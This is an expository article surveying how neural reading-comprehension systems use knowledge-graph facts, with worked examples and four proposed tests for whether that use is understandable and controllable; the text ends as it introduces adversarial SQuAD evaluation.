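# Explicit and Controllable Use of Knowledge-Graph Facts in Neural Reading Comprehension

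## What it means to use background facts explicitly

In reading comprehension, a program receives a passage and a question and must return an answer that the passage supports. Such programs date back to the 1970s, but as Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) recount in *Neural Machine Reading Comprehension*, the early ones relied mostly on hand-written rules and generalised badly. The field grew quickly only after 2015, once researchers had collections of questions large enough to train neural networks. The best-known collection is SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, had crowdworkers write more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia articles, and the answer to each is a stretch of words from the passage.

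Researchers usually report two scores on such questions. Exact match credits an answer only if it matches the reference answer word for word. F1 gives partial credit. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the returned words that are in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference words that the program returned). If the reference is "Brooklyn" and the program returns "in Brooklyn", exact match is 0, precision is 1/2, recall is 1, and F1 is 2 × (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 + 1), or about 0.67.

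Writers leave out facts that they expect readers to supply. *Explicit Utilization of General Knowledge in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Wang and Jiang, 2018) gives the example of a passage on employment, which says that a city's garment industry "is showing a resurgence in Brooklyn". The question is "In what borough is the garment business prominent?" A person can answer "Brooklyn" because they know that Brooklyn is a borough, which the passage does not mention.

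A knowledge graph stores facts as named relations between nodes, which are entities or concepts. Each fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Brooklyn, IsA, borough). The order matters because swapping the subject and object would make this triple false.

People have long used knowledge graphs to answer questions directly. "Which city is the capital of Canada?" can be answered with a lookup, without a passage. Reading comprehension with a graph's help still requires the text. Liu and colleagues write the ordinary task as a function A = F(C, Q), where C is the text, Q the question and A the answer, and the assisted task as A = F(C, Q, K), where K is outside knowledge. A graph can supply the fact that Brooklyn and Queens are boroughs, but the information about where the garment trade is recovering is only in the passage.

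### The graphs and two more datasets

Four graphs recur in this research. The oldest is WordNet (Miller, 1995), a database that links English words to sets of synonyms and connects those sets by relations of meaning, such as the relation between a broad term and a narrower one. Wang and Jiang's Brooklyn fact, that "Brooklyn" is a hyponym, or narrower term, of "borough", comes from this kind of link.

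ConceptNet is a knowledge graph of common-sense facts. *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) gives (dog, HasA, tail) as a typical entry and reports over 21 million links among more than 8 million nodes, with a core set of 36 relations. The nodes are words and phrases, usually not separated by sense, so the single node "lead" covers every meaning of the word.

Freebase and Wikidata store facts about particular people, places and things. Metaweb launched Freebase in 2007, and Google bought it in 2010. *From Freebase to Wikidata* (Pellissier Tanon, Vrandečić and colleagues, 2016) reports that Freebase held more than 3 billion facts about almost 50 million entities when Google froze it in March 2015. Google closed the service on 2 May 2016 but left a copy of the data for download (*OK Google, What Is Your Ontology?*, 2018), so researchers can still use it in experiments. Wikidata, which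 volunteers edit and the Wikimedia Foundation hosts, began in 2012 and has since grown to over 120 million items (Wikimedia Deutschland, *Wikidata & Wikibase*).

Explicit facts are readable, so people can easily find and correct errors in them. When Google offered Freebase's contents to Wikidata, Wikidata's editors declined a bulk import because they could see mistakes, such as Boston, the city in Massachusetts, being listed as a person. However, some facts don't fit into a triple, which has only three slots. Stating that Barack Obama held the presidency from a certain date takes at least four, and Freebase handled such cases with an extra node that tied several triples together. Changing one fact may therefore require changing several entries.

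Much of the later work on graph facts uses questions without passages. *CommonsenseQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018) presents 12,247 five-choice questions built from ConceptNet. Crowdworkers saw one concept, such as "river", with three others that share a relation to it, such as "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley", and wrote questions that only one of the three would answer. *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?* (Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues, 2018) introduced OpenBookQA, which has 5,957 four-choice questions and an "open book" of 1,326 elementary science facts. The book deliberately omits some of the knowledge needed to answer the questions. For example, to decide which of four objects would let the most heat through, the solver has to combine the book's fact that metal conducts heat with the outside knowledge that a steel spoon is metal. Neither dataset is reading comprehension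 in the strict sense, but both test whether a system can use an outside fact to answer a question.

### Vectors, attention and memory in the weights

Neural networks compute with numbers, so a word or a fact has to be converted into numbers before a network can use it. It is usually represented by an embedding, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers. Training gives related items similar embeddings. Speer and colleagues note that word embeddings are often a by-product of training on another task, such as predicting a word from its neighbours. In the fall of 2025, Wikimedia Deutschland released a vector database containing embeddings for about 23 million Wikidata items.

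A network that retrieves several facts for one question needs a way to combine them, and the common one is attention. The network gives each fact i a score s_i, turns the scores into weights, and adds up the embeddings v_i in those proportions:

a_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j), and v = Σ_i a_i v_i.

Suppose a network retrieves three facts about Brooklyn: it is a borough, it is part of New York City, and it has a famous bridge. If their scores are 2, 1 and 0, their attention weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network uses these weights to combine the facts into a single vector v. The later layers produce the answer from v alone, and a person can't read v the way they could read the original triples.

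Language models such as BERT have a second source of facts in their weights, called parametric memory. They first train on large bodies of text by predicting missing words, and their weights absorb much of what the text contains. If Brooklyn appears as a borough in enough of the training text, the model can answer the garment question without a graph. So when a graph is attached, a right answer is no evidence that the model used it.

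### Wang's open question

Wang and Jiang argued in 2018 that when a system encodes graph facts as vectors and mixes them into its representations of words, people can neither understand nor control what effect the facts have. They called this implicit use and proposed their model, the Knowledge Aided Reader, as an explicit alternative.

A year later, Wang (2019) still considered the problem open. *A Study of the Tasks and Models in Machine Reading Comprehension* is a survey written for a doctoral examination at York University in Toronto, dated October 2019 and posted online in January 2020. It ends with three problems for future research, one of which is whether models can use graph knowledge in an "explicit (i.e. understandable and controllable) way".

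One related question is whether a system can use the knowledge graph to turn the passage and question themselves into a graph of words, sentences or even passages, and if so, how a model should get the answer from that new graph. In the other, Wang asked whether there are specific situations in which graph knowledge adds to, or beats, the knowledge that models pick up by training on text. That question was pointed in 2019 because pre-training on text had just transformed the field, with BERT-based models ahead of human scores on several reading tasks, while encoding knowledge graphs had, in Wang's judgement, brought no breakthrough.

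Wang gave two reasons for the disappointment. First, existing systems took single triples or single entity descriptions from the graph and so discarded its structure. A system that processes triples one at a time does not benefit from the fact that Brooklyn, Queens and the Bronx all link to the same city. Second, these systems encoded text rather than the graph itself. They turned triples into sentences, or fetched prose descriptions from Freebase, and ran the result through a network built for text.

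Both points are plausible, but Wang ran no experiment to separate them from other causes, such as graphs that lack the facts a question needs. Both points also concern performance, not whether the facts are used explicitly. A network that took in the graph's whole structure directly would meet both objections and still produce a vector that nobody can read, so the scores could improve without the use of facts becoming explicit.

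### Four tests

The survey contains no procedure for deciding whether a given system is explicit. One working reading, which goes beyond anything Wang wrote, breaks "understandable and controllable" into four tests:

- The reading test: can a person read the facts that the system supplied to the model?
- The cause test: did the fact that the system names as used in fact cause the answer?
- The edit test: does a change to a stored fact change the answers that depend on it, and no others?
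- The gain test: does the model do better with the graph than the same model does without it?

"Understandable" covers reading and cause, and "controllable" covers edits. Gain comes from Wang's question about worth rather than from either word. It belongs on the list because a graph takes effort to build and maintain, and few people will put in that effort if the graph doesn't improve the answers.

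The reading test is the easiest to pass. A triple passes almost by definition, while an embedding fails. Readability is still a matter of degree, since a person can read five triples but not realistically five thousand. A triple about "lead" can also be readable without making clear whether it refers to the metal.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

The cause test is harder because an explanation can be convincing without showing how the model reached its output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects the model's process. An explanation can be either without being the other. Their example is a system with a separate component that learns to write explanations by imitating human ones. Its explanations will sound sensible, but nothing ties them to the process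 that produced the answer. They think confusing plausibility with faithfulness is dangerous, because a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, may assume the explanation gives the model's actual reasons. Their later paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), defines plausibility as independent of both the model's correctness and the explanation's faithfulness.

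Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people to rate explanations therefore cannot measure faithfulness, because raters who knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Checking whether explanations make users better at their jobs does not measure it either. They imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with this tool because the more sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decides.

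Attention weights come from inside the model, but a high weight on a fact may not mean that the model used it. If the borough fact got 0.67 of the weight, that number measures how much of its embedding went into a blend, and later layers may do little with the blend. Jacovi and Goldberg point to several papers from 2019 that cast doubt on attention weights as evidence of what a model used. They hold that a design its makers call "inherently interpretable" has to pass the same checks as any other.

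A more direct check is erasure, which removes a fact and measures how the model's output changes. In an invented example, the model gives "Brooklyn" a probability of 0.90 with all three facts, 0.35 without the borough fact, and 0.88 with only the borough fact. The drop of 0.55 suggests that the borough fact mattered, and the drop of 0.02 suggests that the other two hardly did. Researchers call these two measures comprehensiveness and sufficiency, respectively. Erasure also has a weakness, because it treats facts as if each contributed separately. If the graph also contains a triple that identifies Brooklyn as one of New York's five boroughs, the model may draw on both facts, and removing either one alone may change nothing.

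Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that perfectly faithful explanation is a "unicorn" and that researchers should measure faithfulness by degree, for particular models, tasks and even inputs. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers can still only assess faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions, and the conclusions can differ across tasks and models. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) reports a positive correlation between plausibility and faithfulness on two datasets, with GPT-4o rating plausibility, but cautions that the sample was small. Even a strong correlation would be little help to the judge in the courtroom, who has to assess a single explanation rather than an average.

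### An edit test with numbers

Editing avoids part of this difficulty because an edit should produce a specific new answer, not just any change in the output. Suppose an invented passage reads, "The garment trade is recovering in Brooklyn and, more slowly, in Hoboken," and the question is which borough the trade is recovering in. The graph lists Brooklyn as a borough and Hoboken as a city, so the answer is Brooklyn. We then swap the two facts, making Hoboken the borough. Because this counterfactual edit is false in the world, it can distinguish a model that answers from the graph, which should switch to "Hoboken", from one that answers from parametric memory, which should stay with "Brooklyn".

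Suppose a tester makes a batch of such edits and has 200 questions, of which 40 depend on the edited facts and 160 do not. Two rates matter:

success = dependent answers that move to the new correct answer / all dependent answers

side effects = unrelated answers that change / all unrelated answers

Three imaginary models might come out like this.

| Model | Success | Side effects | Answers that behave as they should |
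|---|---|---|---|
| Answers mostly from the graph | 30 of 40 (75%) | 8 of 160 (5%) | 182 of 200 (91%) |
| Has a graph but makes no use of it | 0 of 40 (0%) | 0 of 160 (0%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| Shifts at almost any edit | 40 of 40 (100%) | 48 of 160 (30%) | 152 of 200 (76%) |

The last column shows why a single figure is not enough. A model with a useless graph scores 80%, only because most of the questions are unrelated to the edit, and that is higher than the score of a model that followed every edit. The other two columns show where each model fails.

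Many language models vary a little from run to run, so the tester should also ask the 160 unrelated questions twice with no edit. If 5 answers change between those two runs, most of the first model's 8 side effects are probably noise. The tester also has to decide in advance which questions depend on a fact, which is difficult when one fact leads to others. If Hoboken becomes a borough of New York, for example, the answer to a question about who its mayor is arguably should change too.

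### Passing one test and failing another

It is tempting to treat the tests as a ladder, with each one implying those below. They don't work that way.

A right answer displayed with a right fact is weak evidence that the model used the fact. In Wang and Jiang's original example, Brooklyn is the only place that the sentence names, so a model can get the answer by picking it, while its interface displays (Brooklyn, IsA, borough) as the reason. The datasets have a similar problem. Mihaylov and colleagues examined 100 of their training questions and found that 21% did not need the science fact that came with them. One asks whether clouds on a rainy day are low, white, small or gray, and its official fact, that clouds produce rain, does not help in choosing. Talmor and colleagues mention the question "What do audiences clap for?", which a crowdworker wrote from a pair of concepts linked by location,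 though the answer depends on social convention.

A fact can also affect the model's answer without giving control over it. Suppose the borough triple helps only because it contains the word "Brooklyn", which draws the model's attention to the same word in the passage. Deleting the triple makes the answer wrong, so the fact passes the cause test. But changing "borough" to "river" leaves the answer as "Brooklyn", because the triple still contains that word. A stored fact can also give control without being readable. An engineer might find that swapping one stored vector for another changes only the intended answers, without knowing how to interpret either vector.

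Gain is also independent of the other properties. A model might take its facts from the graph and change its answers to match every edit, yet answer no more questions correctly than before, because its parametric memory already held the same facts. Such a system could still be useful where facts change often or where somebody must be able to correct them. A model can also gain from a graph without passing any of the other tests. Wang and Jiang compared their reader with a version stripped of its knowledge-aided parts. Such a comparison tests only gain, since it can show that the additions help but not which fact was behind which answer. Even as a test of gain, it needs a further control, because extra components sometimes help regardless of which facts they process. The obvious control is to run the full model again with the same number of facts, shuffled so that they no longer fit the question.

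## Turning facts into vectors, 2017–2018

Wang and Jiang criticized two earlier systems for using graph facts implicitly. One rewrites the facts as sentences, and the other keeps them in a small memory. Both feed the facts into a recurrent network, the standard type of reading comprehension model before BERT. A recurrent network processes a text one word at a time and updates a state vector after each word, so anything the graph contributes has to end up in those vectors.

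An older way to use graphs was to give the program on/off features, such as one that switches on whenever a word can name a city. People can read such features, but Yang and Mitchell (2019) object in *Leveraging Knowledge Bases in LSTMs for Improving Machine Reading* that the features generalise poorly and that WordNet alone can easily produce millions of them. They instead give each concept in the graph an embedding, a method they first presented at a conference in 2017.

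### A sentinel for ignoring the graph

For each word it reads, Yang and Mitchell's network looks up the concepts that the word might stand for. "Clinton", for instance, can be a person or a town. The concepts come from WordNet and from NELL, a knowledge graph built automatically from web pages. The network then uses attention to weight the concepts, scoring each one based on its embedding and the current state vector h.

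Ordinary attention has a flaw here, because its weights must add up to 1. If the graph lists Santiago only as a city, that one concept gets the whole weight, even in the sentence "Santiago is charged with murder." Yang and Mitchell therefore added a sentinel, an extra vector s that the network computes from the text alone and that competes with the concepts for weight:

m = Σ_i a_i v_i + b s, where Σ_i a_i + b = 1, and h_new = h + m.

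If the city concept scores 1 and the sentinel scores 2, the city's weight falls from 1 to about 0.27. Yang and Mitchell plotted the weights for "clinton" in two sentences, and the sentinel got more weight in the one where "in" before the name already suggested a place.

Yang and Mitchell tested the network on finding names and events in text, not on answering questions. On ACE2005, a collection of news and web text, F1 rose from 86.0 to 88.0 for classifying names and from 65.4 to 69.7 for events, compared with the same kind of network without a graph. On a second collection, the gain for names was only 0.5. They attributed this to NELL covering fewer of that collection's names and to its larger training set, which left less for the graph to add. Their plots of concept weights are readable, but they did not check whether a heavily weighted concept caused any particular prediction.

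### Facts rewritten as sentences

*Dynamic Integration of Background Knowledge in Neural NLU Systems* (Weissenborn, Kočiský and Dyer, 2017) used facts to revise the embeddings of the words in the passage and question. The system first collects ConceptNet triples that link a word in the question to a word in the passage. It gives priority to triples whose subject and object are rare in the graph, and keeps up to 50. Simple rules turn each triple into a sentence, so (abdication, IsA, resignation) becomes "Abdication is a resignation."

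A recurrent network reads these sentences. For each word w, the system gathers the vectors that the network produced wherever w occurred, in any inflected form, and takes the largest value in each position. The result, r_w, updates the word's old embedding through a gate u, a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network also computes:

e_new = u ⊙ e_old + (1 − u) ⊙ r_w,

where ⊙ means multiplying position by position. After this step the embedding of "abdication" may carry something of "resignation". An ordinary question-answering network then reads the passage with the new embeddings and never sees the facts themselves.

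The system applies the same procedure to the passage and the question before reading any facts, and this step improved its score more than the facts did. On SQuAD, the plain network had an F1 of 75.9. Revising its embeddings using the passage and question raised F1 to 78.6, and adding ConceptNet facts raised it to 79.7. The facts therefore accounted for 1.1 of the 3.8 points gained. The rest came from a better way of reading the text, but anyone comparing only the full system with the plain network would have attributed those points to the graph.

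Weissenborn and colleagues also removed the facts from a trained system at test time. F1 on SQuAD fell by about 4 points to roughly 75.7, below the 78.6 of the version trained without facts. A network trained with facts evidently comes to depend on them, so the drop shows that the facts affect its answers but overstates how much they helped.

Their most informative experiment used textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. At test time they swapped "synonym" and "antonym" in the facts. Given the fact that "gross" is an antonym of "net", the system judged that "the gross cost" contradicted "the net cost of operations". After the swap, it judged that one followed from the other. Accuracy fell by about 10% on the examples that had a synonym or antonym fact.

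This is a full counterfactual edit, since the swapped facts are false and the answers shown changed as those facts implied. The 10% is not a success rate, because some of those examples did not depend on the swapped fact, and the figure does not separate answers that changed as the fact implied from answers that changed in other ways. For reading comprehension, they removed one relation type at a time instead of swapping facts, and found that synonym and antonym facts again had some of the largest effects on the questions that included them.

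Weissenborn and colleagues also tested when the graph helps most by giving an entailment network less training data and cruder word embeddings. ConceptNet added 2.3 points of accuracy with 10,000 examples, against 0.7 with the full data. The gain did not keep growing as the data shrank, since it was only 0.6 points with 1,000 examples. But the result supports the suspicion behind one of Wang's questions, that a graph adds less once a model has learned plenty from text.

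### The Knowledgeable Reader, step by step

In *Knowledgeable Reader*, Mihaylov and Frank (2018) kept each fact as a separate item that the network could look up. They tested the design on the Children's Book Test. According to Liu and colleagues, each question gives 21 consecutive sentences from a children's book, with one word missing from the last, and the program has to pick that word from ten candidates. Mihaylov and Frank used the questions in which the missing word is a common noun or a name.

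The system first retrieves facts from a part of ConceptNet that contains about 630,000 of them. It gives each end of a triple 4 points if it contains a word from a candidate answer, 3 for a word from the question, and 2 for a word from the story, so a fact that links a candidate to a question word scores 7. The system keeps the highest-scoring facts, usually 50, 100 or 200 per question, with an equal quota for each candidate so that common words don't crowd out rare ones. A limit of 50 leaves five facts per candidate. The point values are chosen by hand, which makes this step easy to inspect and change.

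Next, a recurrent network encodes each triple in order, and each part starts from the state that the previous part left behind:

f_subj = RNN(subject, starting from 0)
f_rel = RNN(relation, starting from f_subj)
f_obj = RNN(object, starting from f_rel)

In the main version, f_subj is the fact's key k_i, which the reader uses to find it, and f_obj is its value v_i, which the reader takes away. Another recurrent network reads the story and the question and produces a vector c for each word. Every word then gives each fact the score c · k_i, and ordinary attention turns these scores into weights a_i for adding up the values:

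g = Σ_i a_i v_i.

The reader mixes this blend of facts with the text vector in equal parts:

c⁺ = 0.5 c + 0.5 g.

There is no sentinel. A word for which none of the 50 facts is relevant still takes half of its new vector from them. Mihaylov and Frank noted that a learned gate could replace the fixed 0.5. In their own version the safeguard comes at the last step, where the reader keeps the text-only vectors and uses them alongside the enriched ones. If q is the vector at the gap in the question and d is the vector of a candidate word in the story, its score is

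W1 (q · d) + W2 (q · d⁺) + W3 (q⁺ · d) + W4 (q⁺ · d⁺).

The four weights W start at 1 and change during training. In one trained reader they ended at 2.13, 1.41, 1.49 and 1.84, with the largest weight on the text-only comparison. For each of the ten candidates, the reader sums the scores from every place where the candidate occurs in the story. It then converts the sums into probabilities.

### A worked example with three facts

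In one test question, somebody brushes the feathers from a bird's ____ and kisses its closed eyes. The answer is "head". A simplified version has two candidates, "head" and "bird", which each occur once in the story. In invented two-number vectors, the gap has q = (1, 0), "head" has d = (0.4, 1) and "bird" has d = (0.6, 0). Based on the text alone, "bird" scores slightly higher than "head", 0.6 to 0.4.

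| Fact | Key | Value | q · key | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (ear, PartOf, head) | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | 2 | 0.67 |
| (feather, PartOf, bird) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.24 |
| (wing, PartOf, bird) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.09 |

The blend at the gap is g = 0.67 × (0, 2) + 0.24 × (1, 0) + 0.09 × (1, 0), or about (0.33, 1.33). Mixing it equally with q gives q⁺ = (0.67, 0.67). The same procedure turns the vector of "head" into (0.53, 0.85) and that of "bird" into (0.53, 0.54). With all four W at 1, the scores are:

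| Comparison | "head" | "bird" |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question, plain story | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Plain question, enriched story | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Enriched question, plain story | 0.93 | 0.40 |
| Enriched question, enriched story | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Sum | 2.77 | 2.24 |

The probability of "head" rises from 45% with the text alone to 63%. Mihaylov and Frank describe a similar pattern for the real question, where enriching the question helped but enriching only the story did not settle the answer.

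### What the facts added

On common nouns, the reader answered 67.6% of the test questions correctly, compared with 64.8% for the same reader without facts. On names, it scored 71.4%, compared with 70.3%. Each test set has 2,500 questions, so these gains come to about 71 and 28 questions. A score on a test of that size has a standard error of nearly one point, so the gain on names is hard to distinguish from noise. That gain also depended on the settings: the best version for names used 100 facts and enriched only the story, while the full model with 50 facts scored 70.2%, no better than the reader without facts.

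Raising the limit from 50 to 500 facts did not help much on common nouns either. The score stayed between 67.2% and 68.1%. Several models that had no graph but read the story more than once did better, the best scoring 71.9%, and people score 81.6%.

Adding facts also turned some correct answers into wrong ones. In one story a rope hangs from a cliff, and the question involves climbing up. The text-only score was highest for "cliff", but the enriched reader chose "sea". Mihaylov and Frank traced this error to facts such as (inlet, PartOf, sea), and noted that the graph lacked facts about actions, such as people climbing cliffs.

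### Three meanings of "explicit"

Both groups described their own use of facts as "explicit", but they meant different things by it. Weissenborn and colleagues called their facts explicit because the system reads them from an outside source at test time rather than storing them in its weights. Mihaylov and Frank called that system's use of facts implicit because the facts affect the answer only through revised word embeddings. They called their own use explicit because the attention weights show which facts the model attended to for a given question, and they considered this transparency one of the model's main advantages.

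Wang and Jiang put both systems in the implicit category, even though the Knowledgeable Reader's attention weights are visible. They gave little evidence for this classification. They showed that their own Knowledge Aided Reader scored higher on SQuAD than the system of Weissenborn and colleagues, but SQuAD scores don't measure whether people can understand or control a system. They did not compare the Knowledge Aided Reader with the Knowledgeable Reader.

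The four tests make the disagreement easier to settle, because the two sides were talking about different tests. Mihaylov and Frank had the reading test in mind, and they have a good case there because the reader's facts are ordinary triples, each with a number. But the full record is harder to read than their diagrams, which show only the gap and the leading candidates. A common-noun story averages 461 words, and each word has its own weights over 50 facts, so there are about 23,000 weights per question.

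A fact's weight can't show whether it passes the cause test, that is, whether the answer depended on it, because the reader computes the weight from the gap and the keys before it compares any candidates. In the worked example, deleting the ear fact cuts the probability of "head" from 63% to 35%, so the fact mattered. If the story had pointed strongly to "head", with d = (2, 1), the probability would be about 99% with or without the ear fact, yet the fact's weight at the gap would still be 0.67.

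A second problem is that a key in the main version depends only on the subject, so (dog, HasA, tail) and (dog, Desires, bone) get equal weight whatever the question. Mihaylov and Frank also tried using f_obj as the key, which would distinguish such facts. This version scored 67.5% on common nouns, almost the same as the main version, so the finer distinction apparently did little for accuracy.

They compared the reader's scores with and without the blended facts, and counted how many answers flipped from wrong to right and from right to wrong. This shows that the facts as a group changed answers, but not which fact was responsible, and they reported no test that removed facts one by one. For a question about the emperor's new clothes, they could only "speculate" that the fact linking "clothes" to "undressed" was responsible. In the bird question, the fact a person would expect, (eyes, PartOf,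 head), was not among the 50, and the fact about ears got the highest weight at the gap. The ear fact may have supplied the word "head", but it isn't a plausible explanation. Checks of this kind on attention over graphs came later, with graph networks.

Mihaylov and Frank reported no edit test either, though their design needed one. Changing (ear, PartOf, head) to (ear, PartOf, tail) would leave the key unchanged. If retrieval returned the same facts, every attention weight would also stay the same and only the blended vectors would differ, so someone inspecting the weights could not tell that the edit had done anything. An edit could also affect questions to which the fact is irrelevant. This can happen only when the system retrieves the fact, but most of the 50 facts it retrieves for a question are likely to be irrelevant, and all of them enter the blend.

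On this evidence, Wang and Jiang were right that the Knowledgeable Reader had not shown explicit use in their sense, but they went too far in saying that nobody could control facts in vector form. The synonym and antonym swap is direct evidence of some control, and it comes from the system that both later pairs of researchers called implicit. Nobody in this exchange measured side effects. Both systems performed better with facts than without them, but neither team reported the control experiment with shuffled facts.

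Other researchers also doubted that this kind of memory was transparent. In *Knowledge Based Machine Reading Comprehension*, Sun, Guo and colleagues (2018) built one reader that finds an answer by following a path of one or two triples, and another that blends facts in a key-value memory. They described the second as more powerful but less interpretable, a judgement about the designs rather than a test result.

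A network can also avoid blending by choosing a single fact. *Incorporating External Knowledge into Machine Reading for Generative Question Answering* (Bi, Wu and colleagues, 2019) presents a system that writes its answer word by word, taking each word from the question, the passage, a general vocabulary or the graph. To take a word from the graph, it selects one fact and copies that fact's object. Asked what psychopathy is, it wrote "Psychopathy is a personality disorder", with "personality" copied from a fact. Bi and colleagues called this explicit as well, and with better reason, since the copied word certainly came from the selected fact. However, the choice among as many as 1,000 facts still depends on learned vectors, so editing the object would change the copied word only if the system still chose the same fact.

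## The Knowledge Aided Reader, 2018–2019

*Exploring Machine Reading Comprehension with Explicit Knowledge* (Wang and Jiang, 2018) presents the Knowledge Aided Reader, which uses WordNet to find words in a passage and question that have related meanings. By design, the network receives only a list of these connections, not the facts themselves, and uses it to guide its attention. The first version reached an F1 of 81.1 on SQuAD's development set, a collection of about 10,000 questions whose answers are public. The final version, which Wang and Jiang presented at a conference in Florence in July 2019, reached 84.9.

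The control Wang and Jiang had in mind was over how much knowledge the network receives. This is weaker than being able to change one fact and get a correspondingly different answer.

### From WordNet to connected words

WordNet groups synonyms into sets called synsets. A word with several senses belongs to several synsets, and a program can follow a chain of relations from one synset to another. In Wang and Jiang's example, keratin is a substance in feathers, a feather is part of a bird, and a parrot is a kind of bird, so a chain of three relations, or hops, leads from "keratin" to "parrot".

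If chains could have any length, they could in theory link every synset to every other, and the connections would mean nothing. Wang and Jiang therefore set a maximum number of hops, κ. Let S(w) be the synsets that contain the word w, and let S_κ(w) be those synsets plus all the synsets within κ hops of them. Word 1 connects to word 2 if

S_κ(word 1) ∩ S(word 2) ≠ ∅,

which means that the extended synsets of the first word include at least one synset of the second.

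At κ = 0, two words connect only if they share a synset. This includes synonyms such as "facilitate" and "help", which Wang and Jiang use to explain how a reader could answer a question about what helps students learn. Repeated words also connect, because the rule excludes a word's own position but not its other occurrences, so "garment" in a question connects to "garment" in the passage. Some of the reader's "general knowledge" is therefore ordinary word matching, which needs no graph.

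At κ = 1, "borough" connects to "Brooklyn". The *Brooklyn* entry in HyperDic, an online dictionary based on WordNet, lists Brooklyn as an instance of a borough and as a part of New York City. ConceptNet's *borough* entry also lists the Bronx, Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island as instances. If a passage mentions both Brooklyn and Queens, "borough" connects to both. At κ = 2, Brooklyn and Queens also connect to each other, since one hop leads from Brooklyn up to "borough" and a second leads down to Queens.

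The program runs this check on every passage and question in advance. For each word w, it produces a set E_w containing the position of each passage word that w connects to. In the sentence about the garment industry, "Brooklyn" is the 21st word, so the set for "borough" contains 21. The network receives only these positions, not the synsets, the relations or the number of hops. It would get the same 21 if WordNet listed Brooklyn as a part of a borough rather than an instance of one.

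### How the positions steer attention

A recurrent network first reads the passage and the question and produces a context vector c_w for each word. The next layer is mutual attention, which compares passage words with question words. Before the comparison, the reader enriches each word's vector with the vectors of the words it connects to. It scores each connected position j, and ordinary attention over those positions alone turns the scores t_j into weights a_j for a blend:

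t_j = v · tanh(W c_j + U c_w), for j in E_w

c_w⁺ = Σ_{j in E_w} a_j c_j

Here v, W and U are numbers that the network learns, and tanh squeezes each value into the range from −1 to 1. A further learned layer combines c_w and c_w⁺ into an enriched vector c_w*. The reader then gives every pair of a passage word p and a question word q a similarity score:

s(p, q) = u · [c_p* ; c_q* ; c_p* ⊙ c_q*],

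where u is also learned and the semicolons mean joining the vectors end to end. The score itself is a standard one from earlier readers. The positions restrict only the blend c_w⁺, and every passage word can still match every question word.

The restriction is much stricter in the self-attention layer, where passage words exchange information with one another. In an ordinary reader, each passage word draws on all the others. In the Knowledge Aided Reader, the word at position i draws only on the positions in E_i. If g_i is the word's vector after mutual attention, the layer computes

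g_i⁺ = Σ_{j in E_i} b_j g_j,

with weights b_j that come from the same kind of learned score. Suppose the passage mentions Queens as well as Brooklyn, and the two connect only to each other. In this layer, "Brooklyn" can then draw on "Queens" but not on "garment", even though the garment trade is what the question is about. The link between Brooklyn and garments has to come from the recurrent networks, which read the sentence in order. A final layer predicts where the answer starts and ends.

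### Brooklyn and the borough in numbers

A simplified version of the mutual attention layer shows what one connection does. Three passage words have invented two-number vectors: "employment" is (1, 0), "garment" is (1, 1) and "Brooklyn" is (0, 2). The question word "borough" is (1, 0). To keep the arithmetic short, the similarity score is the dot product of two vectors, the enriched vector is the unweighted average of c_w and c_w⁺, and the passage words keep their original vectors.

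Without the connection, "borough" scores 0 with "Brooklyn" and 1 with each of the other words. With it, E_borough contains only the position of "Brooklyn", so that position has weight 1 and c⁺ is the vector of "Brooklyn". The enriched vector of "borough" is (0.5, 1), halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 2).

| Passage word | Score without connection | Share of attention | Score with connection | Share of attention |
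|---|---|---|---|---|
| employment | 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| garment | 1.0 | 0.42 | 1.5 | 0.33 |
| Brooklyn | 0.0 | 0.16 | 2.0 | 0.55 |

The connection raises Brooklyn's share from 0.16 to 0.55. Any word connected to position 21 would move towards "Brooklyn" in the same way, so the rise doesn't depend on what a borough is.

If the passage also mentioned Queens, "borough" would have two connections, and the weight would be divided between them according to the learned scores. Scores of 1 for Brooklyn and 0 for Queens would give weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Both places are boroughs, so WordNet provides no basis for choosing between them. The difference in scores has to come from the context vectors, which reflect the surrounding text.

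### More connections, up to a point

Wang and Jiang trained the reader with six settings of κ and measured each on the development set.

| κ | Connections per word | F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.39 | 82.8 | 74.2 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 83.1 | 74.6 |
| 2 | 1.24 | 83.5 | 75.1 |
| 3 | 2.21 | 84.9 | 76.7 |
| 4 | 3.68 | 84.3 | 75.9 |
| 5 | 5.58 | 83.8 | 75.3 |

This is a fairly clean experiment, since the network's design stays the same and only the connections change. F1 rises by 2.1 points up to κ = 3 and then falls by 1.1. Wang and Jiang attribute the fall to the growing share of useless connections that longer chains bring in. The keratin example fits this explanation, since probably few questions depend on knowing that parrots contain keratin.

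The height of the peak is less certain, because Wang and Jiang used the same development set to choose κ and to report the result. On SQuAD's hidden test set, the reader's F1 was 83.5, which is 1.4 points lower than on the development set. The five rival systems in their comparison all scored slightly higher on the test set than on the development set. Some of the advantage of κ = 3 may therefore come from tuning.

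### Sentences written to mislead

Wang and Jiang focused more on robustness. They argued that people are harder to distract than machines because people bring general knowledge to a text, and they tested this on two altered versions of SQuAD. Jia and Liang had built both versions in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017) by adding a misleading sentence to the end of each passage.

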